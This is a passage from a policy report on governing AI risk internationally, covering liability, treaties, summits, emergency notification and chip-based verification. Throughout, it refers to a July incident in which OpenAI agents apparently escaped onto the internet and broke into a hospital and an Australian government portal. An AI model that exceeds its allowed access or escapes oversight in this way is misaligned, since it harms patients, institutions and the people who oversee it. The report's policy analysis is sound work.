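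The articles are harder to apply to software because the Commission limited them to harm through "physical consequences". Fumes easily meet that test. An AI agent that causes a death by disabling a hospital arguably does too, but one that wipes a bank's records probably doesn't. Biased hiring and slanted answers about history fall well outside it.

In 2017, experts who met at NATO's cyber-defence centre in Estonia concluded that states must act against seriously harmful cyber operations from their territory even when the damage is not physical. But they said this duty generally begins when the state knows or should know about a particular operation, and they rejected a general duty to prevent future ones. American officials may not have known what OpenAI's agents were doing until after the attack, so the United States would probably not have broken the rule. Several governments, including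 those of Britain and Israel, also doubt that the duty is binding in cyberspace.

States must also respect one another's sovereignty. EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction* (2026) observes that key sectors and services are beginning to depend on AI, so interference with it could disrupt how a country is run. But the duty to respect sovereignty concerns states' own conduct, so it would apply more readily to a military agent that escaped into a foreign network than to a company's agent that did the same.

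Bot Mutiny reports that in June an OpenAI agent got into a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and that the Australian government learned of it from an email. Australia could ask whether the United States had taken reasonable care, and might mention that the White House was trying to weaken state AI laws at the time. Australia would still have to show serious harm, and a brief intrusion is unlikely to qualify.

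Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, argue that technology leaders' warnings about the dangers of AI call for urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. Those warnings could also count as evidence under the existing rule, because a government whose own companies repeatedly warn that their products might cause a disaster will find it hard to say later that nobody could have known.

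Australia would also need a court or tribunal to hear its claim. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states consent, and neither the United States nor China accepts its general jurisdiction. The Trail case went to arbitration because two friendly governments wanted to settle it. The rule is therefore useful mainly in negotiation, where a government can argue that the law requires what it is asking for.

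Space law goes further, because a 1972 convention makes any state that launches an object pay for damage it does on the ground, without proof of fault, even if a company built it. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris across northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed C$6 million and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million. The convention shows that states will sometimes accept strict liability for a dangerous technology, though in 1972 only a handful could launch anything and governments ran nearly all launches.

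### Can payment deal with a catastrophe?

The usual argument for liability is that it helps prevent harm. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes it as a direct financial reason to look for risks and build protections before release. This reasoning is sound for accidents that a company can afford, but not for larger ones.

A developer with assets of $20 billion might consider running a test that has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so society would gain from any precaution that removed the risk for less than that. Because bankruptcy protects shareholders from losses beyond the company's assets, the company can lose at most $20 billion, and its own expected loss is $200 million. If the precaution costs $500 million, a company that considers only money will skip it.

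Before the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Japanese law made the operator's liability unlimited but required only ¥120 billion of insurance for the plant. Compensation has since passed ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times as much, and the government had to finance the payments and take control of the company. Victims received compensation because the Japanese state could afford it. A poorer state might not have managed, and no state has formally agreed to back any of the companies that train frontier models.

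Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, thinks the law could be changed to deal with this. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, activities for which people must pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. Such strict liability would spare victims from having to prove negligence, but it would not make a bankrupt company able to pay them.

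For catastrophes too large for a developer to pay for afterwards, Weil has proposed making companies pay in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases. Suppose one catastrophe costing $1 trillion is likely for every thousand minor accidents. A court would add $1 billion to the damages for each minor accident, so that the developer would pay for the larger risk while it still could and have a strong incentive to reduce it. However, nobody knows the actual ratio, and the public record of incidents is far too sparse to estimate it. The US Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual harm, which would allow less than $100 million for an accident that did $10 million of damage.

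In a commentary for the legal research institute LawAI, Weil agrees with critics that existing tort law deters very large harms too weakly, but he doesn't think this weakness is inherent in tort law. His *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), written after the July attack, proposes three changes to make companies answer for catastrophic risks.

*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) describes a debate in which Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar in Texas, takes the opposing side. Frazier thinks it is premature to rely on tort law while norms for AI are still forming, and he worries that different rules in each state would hurt smaller developers. His concern about small firms is reasonable, but it applies less to companies that can afford to train a frontier model. Norms also often form through court decisions, which weakens the argument for waiting.

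No reform of damages can repair irreversible harm such as a patient's death, though money can replace a hospital's computers and support the patient's family. After a disaster on the scale that some researchers fear, there might be no functioning court to hear a claim. Liability suits accidents short of that scale, which are also the most likely ones. For the largest accidents, insurance would do more good as a condition of running a test than as a source of money afterwards. American nuclear operators cannot run a reactor without insurance. If developers had needed insurance before testing an agent's hacking skills, an insurer with money at stake would at least have asked OpenAI how it meant to keep its agents off the internet.

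## International agreements and emergency coordination

A government worried about an AI developer in another country usually has to go through that country's government, and the two may have no arrangement for doing so. Existing international arrangements on AI often bring governments together and keep them fairly well informed, but they legally bind very few of them.

### A treaty waiting for ratifications

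The Council of Europe's convention is the only treaty about AI in general. It is not yet in force, although some websites say it is. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed only the EU's, which counts towards the five but not the three. Once the convention has the ratifications it needs, it will take effect on the first day of the month following a three-month wait.

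Countries that join the treaty must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of the EU describes the contents as "general principles and obligations", and most of them give governments a lot of discretion. Members must assess and reduce risks, let people challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights, and consider banning uses they find incompatible with those rights. The article on equality covers biased hiring software. Another article protects people's ability to form opinions freely, which is the closest any AI treaty comes to addressing information control. No article deals specifically with large accidents, although a disaster that killed people would affect their rights.

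The convention exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exception to the exemption is wider than the one in the EU's AI Act, which depends on whether a test took place in real-world conditions. The convention therefore seems to cover a test in which agents might break into a hospital. But it creates no court or fines. Members only have to report to one another on what they have done, within two years of joining and periodically after that.

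The United States signed the treaty under President Biden but has not ratified it, so the treaty would not yet apply to most frontier developers even if it were in force. The EU's ratification also changes little for companies in Europe, because the EU declared that it would apply the treaty to them through the AI Act. The treaty would add more in countries such as Ukraine and Uruguay, which have signed it but have no comparable law.

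### Autonomous weapons

The Council of Europe's AI convention does not cover national defence. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons separately at the UN since 2014, and experts meet in Geneva under a 1980 treaty on inhumane conventional weapons. Their draft would have states ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used in line with the law of war and regulate the rest, for example by limiting where and for how long a weapon may choose its own targets.

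Most governments want a binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked for a treaty by the end of 2026. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. A year later the United States also voted against a similar resolution.

The Geneva forum works by consensus, so one country can block a result that 160 others want. The experts had to report to a review conference scheduled for November 2026, but their mandate was only to draft possible elements of an agreement, not to negotiate one. Supporters of an agreement could therefore realistically hope only for a decision to start negotiating. They could also negotiate a treaty outside the forum, as countries did to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out of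 both bans.

Even a strong treaty would not address most of premise 2. The talks concern weapons that apply force to people and objects, so they probably would not cover an AI agent that an army had trained to break into computer networks.

### Scientific advice

More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisers. Bengio and colleagues review the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work. They make no policy recommendations, so governments that disagree about regulation can more easily support the report. The United States still declined to back the 2026 edition.

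The team also publishes shorter updates between editions because a yearly report goes out of date quickly. Its writers have no right to see information that companies keep private, which is a bigger limitation. The 2026 report came out in February, so it could not cover the July attack. Even an edition published in mid-June would have missed the message board that OpenAI's staff had already seen.

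The UN now has its own scientific body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve for three years and write a yearly summary of the evidence on civilian uses of AI. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while China and most American allies voted in favour. The panel covers much of the same ground as Bengio's team, but all UN members had a say in choosing it, which may help its findings gain acceptance in countries that see AI safety as a rich-country concern.

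The UN's climate panel is a precedent for such a body. It published its first assessment in 1990, and governments agreed on a climate convention two years later, but emissions kept rising for decades. This suggests that shared evidence can help governments start negotiating, but that governments that accept the evidence may still be unwilling to bear the cost of acting on it.

### Summits

The scientific panel's reports feed into the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, ended the day before OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls it the first dedicated meeting on the subject for all UN members. Kenya takes part on the same terms as the United States, but governments designed the dialogue to end in a summary by its chairs, not a negotiated text.

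A separate series of summits began at Bletchley Park.

| Summit | Main result | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | A declaration on frontier risks; the scientific reports | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies promised safety frameworks; several governments agreed to link their AI safety institutes | Signed | Did not sign, though one Chinese company joined |
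| Paris, February 2025 | A statement on open and inclusive AI, with little on safety | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | A declaration on access to AI and its benefits | Signed | Signed |

The meetings grew larger as their focus moved away from safety. The Seoul meeting probably had the most practical effect, because the promises companies made there led to frameworks that American states now require. The network of safety institutes survives under the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and its members ran the joint tests in ten languages that Vij and colleagues reported. The United States and China both signed the New Delhi declaration, which requires almost nothing of them.

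### The calls of autumn 2026

Safety returned to the agenda after July, when staff of AI companies issued a statement titled *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, the sponsors of the American state laws published their own proposal for joint pacing. Both groups addressed a problem that a single company cannot solve, since a company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors.

National leaders followed on 21 September with *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories come from 20 countries and the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) put the number of countries at 21. Finland may have been counted twice, since its president and prime minister both signed, or another country may have joined, since the statement was open to new signatories.

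The leaders made three requests:

- Companies should adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and help every region get access to expertise.
- UN members should "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI passes certain levels of capability.

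The first request is oddly addressed, because only a government can make testing mandatory. EU members already have such a law. Many of the other signatories could pass one, including South Africa, where Schwab and colleagues found no provisions in any of the four areas they examined. Stanciuc lists the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India among those that had not signed.

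France held its own meeting on 9 November, and the resulting declaration goes further in some respects. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". The AI Act's coverage is most doubtful at that stage. The signatories, which include OpenAI and Hugging Face, also recognise the value of sharing information about "AI control incidents" and other early signs of serious harm, which would include near misses.

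Published versions of the declaration list different signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. The Dutch government's text, posted a day later, lists nine governments, including the United Kingdom and Japan, and nine companies, omitting Sakana AI of Japan. It also adds verification to the areas where results are urgent. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta and China did not sign. The United States did not sign either, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks.

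The French group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and it indeed sets no shared limit on risk and no penalty for breaking a promise. The signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with alerts between governments. A company that publishes its shutdown promise could still face legal consequences in California, which can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework.

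Two weeks later, at the Bridgetown summit, Guterres asked for a framework within a year. Xinhua reports that he wanted credible, independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) adds that he wanted the framework to be globally inclusive. Participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips for poorer countries, which would at least let those countries' scientists test models themselves.

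Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, almost eleven months before his deadline. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, may have a better chance of pursuing an agreement, because he wants to broker one while Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and India. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's response to September's speeches at the UN, welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but said the situation required practical solutions.

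### What Washington and Beijing want

The American government has objected to global bodies on principle. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". He repeated the point in New Delhi in February 2026, arguing that bureaucracy and central control would keep people from benefiting from AI. He wants countries to build their own AI industries with American technology. Also that February, American diplomats called the UN's scientific panel an overreach.

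The United States also has a practical reason to refuse. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that it hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so an international agreement would mostly limit its own industry. Bessent's presence in Paris suggests officials will at least discuss the risks, and the voluntary testing programme of June 2026 shows they take some of them seriously.

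In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a global body called the World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. He warned that governance was fragmented and that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China also wants the UN to play the main role in AI governance. These positions appeal to countries that fear being shut out, and they serve China's interest in weakening American controls on chips.

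Wilkinson and colleagues argue that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. A body built on Li's proposal would therefore be more likely to spread technology and write standards than to check what Chinese laboratories are doing. The US and Chinese governments differ more in their public positions than in practice, since neither has offered to let foreigners inspect its developers. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the divide between them as growing.

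### The first day of an emergency

Governments that disagree about regulation can still agree to warn each other, as the Soviet Union and the United States did after Chernobyl. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the outside world learned of it two days later, when radiation set off alarms at a Swedish power station. By 26 September, governments had adopted a convention on early notification, which requires a state to immediately tell the International Atomic Energy Agency and any country that might be affected what happened, where and when. The duty also applies when a dangerous release is only likely.

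Each member names a contact who can be reached at any hour, and the agency keeps an emergency centre open day and night. Members also practise together, as in June 2025, when more than 75 countries took part in an exercise based on an imaginary accident in Romania.

In aviation, by contrast, no single centre runs the response. The country where a plane crashes must quickly notify the countries that registered, operated, designed and built it, and all of them may send investigators. A preliminary report is due within 30 days. The purpose of the investigation is to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. The rules also cover serious incidents in which a crash nearly happened.

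Notification does not guarantee action. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, American regulators let the model keep flying, and a second crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. China grounded the planes the next day, and the United States did so two days later. Because the investigations were shared, other countries could act without waiting for the United States.

In finance, supervisors from several countries form a crisis group for each of the largest banks and plan in advance how to close it. Central banks have standing arrangements to lend one another currency. These plans can also fail. When Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023, the Swiss government set aside the prepared plan and arranged a sale to UBS over a weekend. Even so, the foreign supervisors already knew whom to contact.

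| Field | Duty to notify other countries | Standing contacts | Joint exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Yes, including likely releases | National contacts and a central office, always on call | Regular and worldwide |
| Aviation | Yes, including serious near misses | National investigators | Mostly regional |
| Finance | Mostly through agreements between supervisors | A crisis group for each of the largest banks | Regular among major economies |
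| AI | No worldwide duty | Mainly borrowed from cybersecurity | Few |

Very few international arrangements exist for coordinating the response to an AI emergency. EU member states share some incident reports under the AI Act, and since 2024 the UN has kept a directory of national contacts for cyber incidents. These would help if an AI accident looked like a cyberattack, but they might not help if a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice in twenty countries, because the cybersecurity officials in the directory would have no reason to know about it.

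On the first day after the break-in at the Antwerp hospital, Belgian officials would have little more than the hospital's own early warning. No one in the United States would have a clear duty to tell them whose AI agent had broken in. The officials would also have no agreed way to ask the developer to stop the agent, save its logs or check whether it had reached other hospitals.

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend preparing some of this in advance, including diplomatic back channels like the Cold War's "red phones", formal emergency powers for AI safety institutes and tested procedures for shutting down models. A hotline would be the cheapest of these. It would be most useful if a government mistook a foreign company's runaway agents for a deliberate attack, a situation Schneier worried about.

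### What a treaty would verify

Agreements to warn other countries about accidents need little verification, because a country gains almost nothing by falsely reporting one. Limits on AI development need more, because anyone who cheats might get ahead. Most proposals for such limits therefore try to verify how chips are used, since chips are physical objects and easier to track than ideas.

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, describes a system for doing this in three steps:

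1. Each AI chip occasionally saves a record of the model weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a log of its training run. Inspectors check that the log accounts for the records on the chips and that the run obeyed the rules.
3. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can collect a large number in secret.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a developer used 2% of its chips for a forbidden run and inspectors picked 200 at random, the chance of missing all of those chips would be about 0.98²⁰⁰, or 1.8%. The calculation applies only to chips that inspectors know about, which excludes the estimated 660,000 that smugglers have taken into China. Shavit also acknowledges that parts of his design depend on solving open technical problems.

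The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Owners of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to have them monitored. People could keep using existing models.

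The limit of 16 chips makes sense given how long a secret training run would take. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ in practice. Sixteen would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Ten thousand, under 2% of the estimated number smuggled into China, would need about three days. The treaty therefore could not work until most of the hidden chips were found.

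The draft acknowledges that better training methods could weaken the agreement, since a developer might achieve more with the same number of operations. To slow this down, it would also ban some research, but research is much harder to verify than chips, and the ban would restrict what scientists may study and publish. The draft also acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. The world would also give up whatever a more capable model could have done for medicine or science. Whether the agreement is worth that loss depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks the catastrophe is, and the expert surveys cannot settle that.

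A less intrusive idea is to verify governments instead of chips. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify whether each country supervises its AI companies adequately. Members would refuse imports that depended on AI from uncertified countries. Aviation has a similar system, in which airlines can lose access to foreign airports if their home country supervises them poorly. The scheme would not require giving foreigners a model's weights, but a country could pass the inspection and still fail to detect a secret project. Trade sanctions against the United States or China would also be expensive for the countries imposing them.

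### A treaty now, later or not at all

Supporters of an immediate treaty argue that it must come before the danger, because a loss of control might be impossible to reverse. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* warns that AI could become increasingly hard for humans to control in the coming years. More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, signed it in September 2025. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). With less than a month left, governments have not reached that agreement.

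The missed deadline does not refute the argument for a treaty. Only a treaty could stop every frontier developer from using a less careful rival as an excuse, and no collection of national laws could guarantee that. But the treaty would have to include the United States and China. The September signatories could agree on one and still leave most frontier training unregulated.

Wilkinson and colleagues think the deadlock will last until a crisis forces governments to act. They argue that after a disaster, governments decide faster, face weaker vetoes, and use whatever plans are ready. Chernobyl fits this pattern well, as does the 2008 financial crisis, which led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter international rules for banks. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend writing treaty texts now so that diplomats do not have to start from nothing.

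Other cases fit this pattern less well. Governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them widely in war. COVID-19 killed millions of people, yet countries did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, and by then the United States was leaving the World Health Organization. Wilkinson and colleagues treat the pandemic as a warning about poor preparation. The pandemic may also show that a crisis can deepen the disputes that blocked agreement, especially if each side blames the other for causing it.

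The July attack gives some support to their view. Within five months it had helped produce a leaders' call, the Paris declaration and a summit in Barbados, none of them binding. The near miss apparently persuaded governments to meet but not to accept limits. Wilkinson and colleagues do not recommend waiting for something worse, which would be a poor strategy if the first real disaster were also the largest.

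A third view is that national laws and technical cooperation are enough. Only a few countries host frontier developers, so good rules there would protect everyone, and engineers can agree on tests while diplomats negotiate. UK AISI's *UK-Germany Joint Statement on advanced AI safety and security* describes this kind of cooperation between Britain and Germany. A major advantage of this approach is that nobody has to persuade China or the United States to sign an agreement. It would also be enough for most kinds of bias, which a country can regulate when an employer or a bank uses the system.

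Current AI governance covers accidents less well, because the countries at risk have no say in the laws that protect them. Congress could override the American state laws, and a Belgian safety institute would have no formal way to object. Cooperation on tests also creates no duty to warn anyone, so governments whose scientists use the same benchmark could still keep silent about an escaped AI agent.

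A narrow agreement on warnings has the best prospects of any binding measure. It would require governments to report serious AI incidents and near misses to countries that might be affected, keep an official on call and hold a joint exercise once a year. It would avoid China's main objection because it would not require access to anyone's model weights, and America's because it would not create a regulator above national governments. The Soviet Union accepted more than this in 1986. But governments can report only the incidents they know about, and so far only a few jurisdictions legally require developers to tell their own government that an AI agent has escaped.
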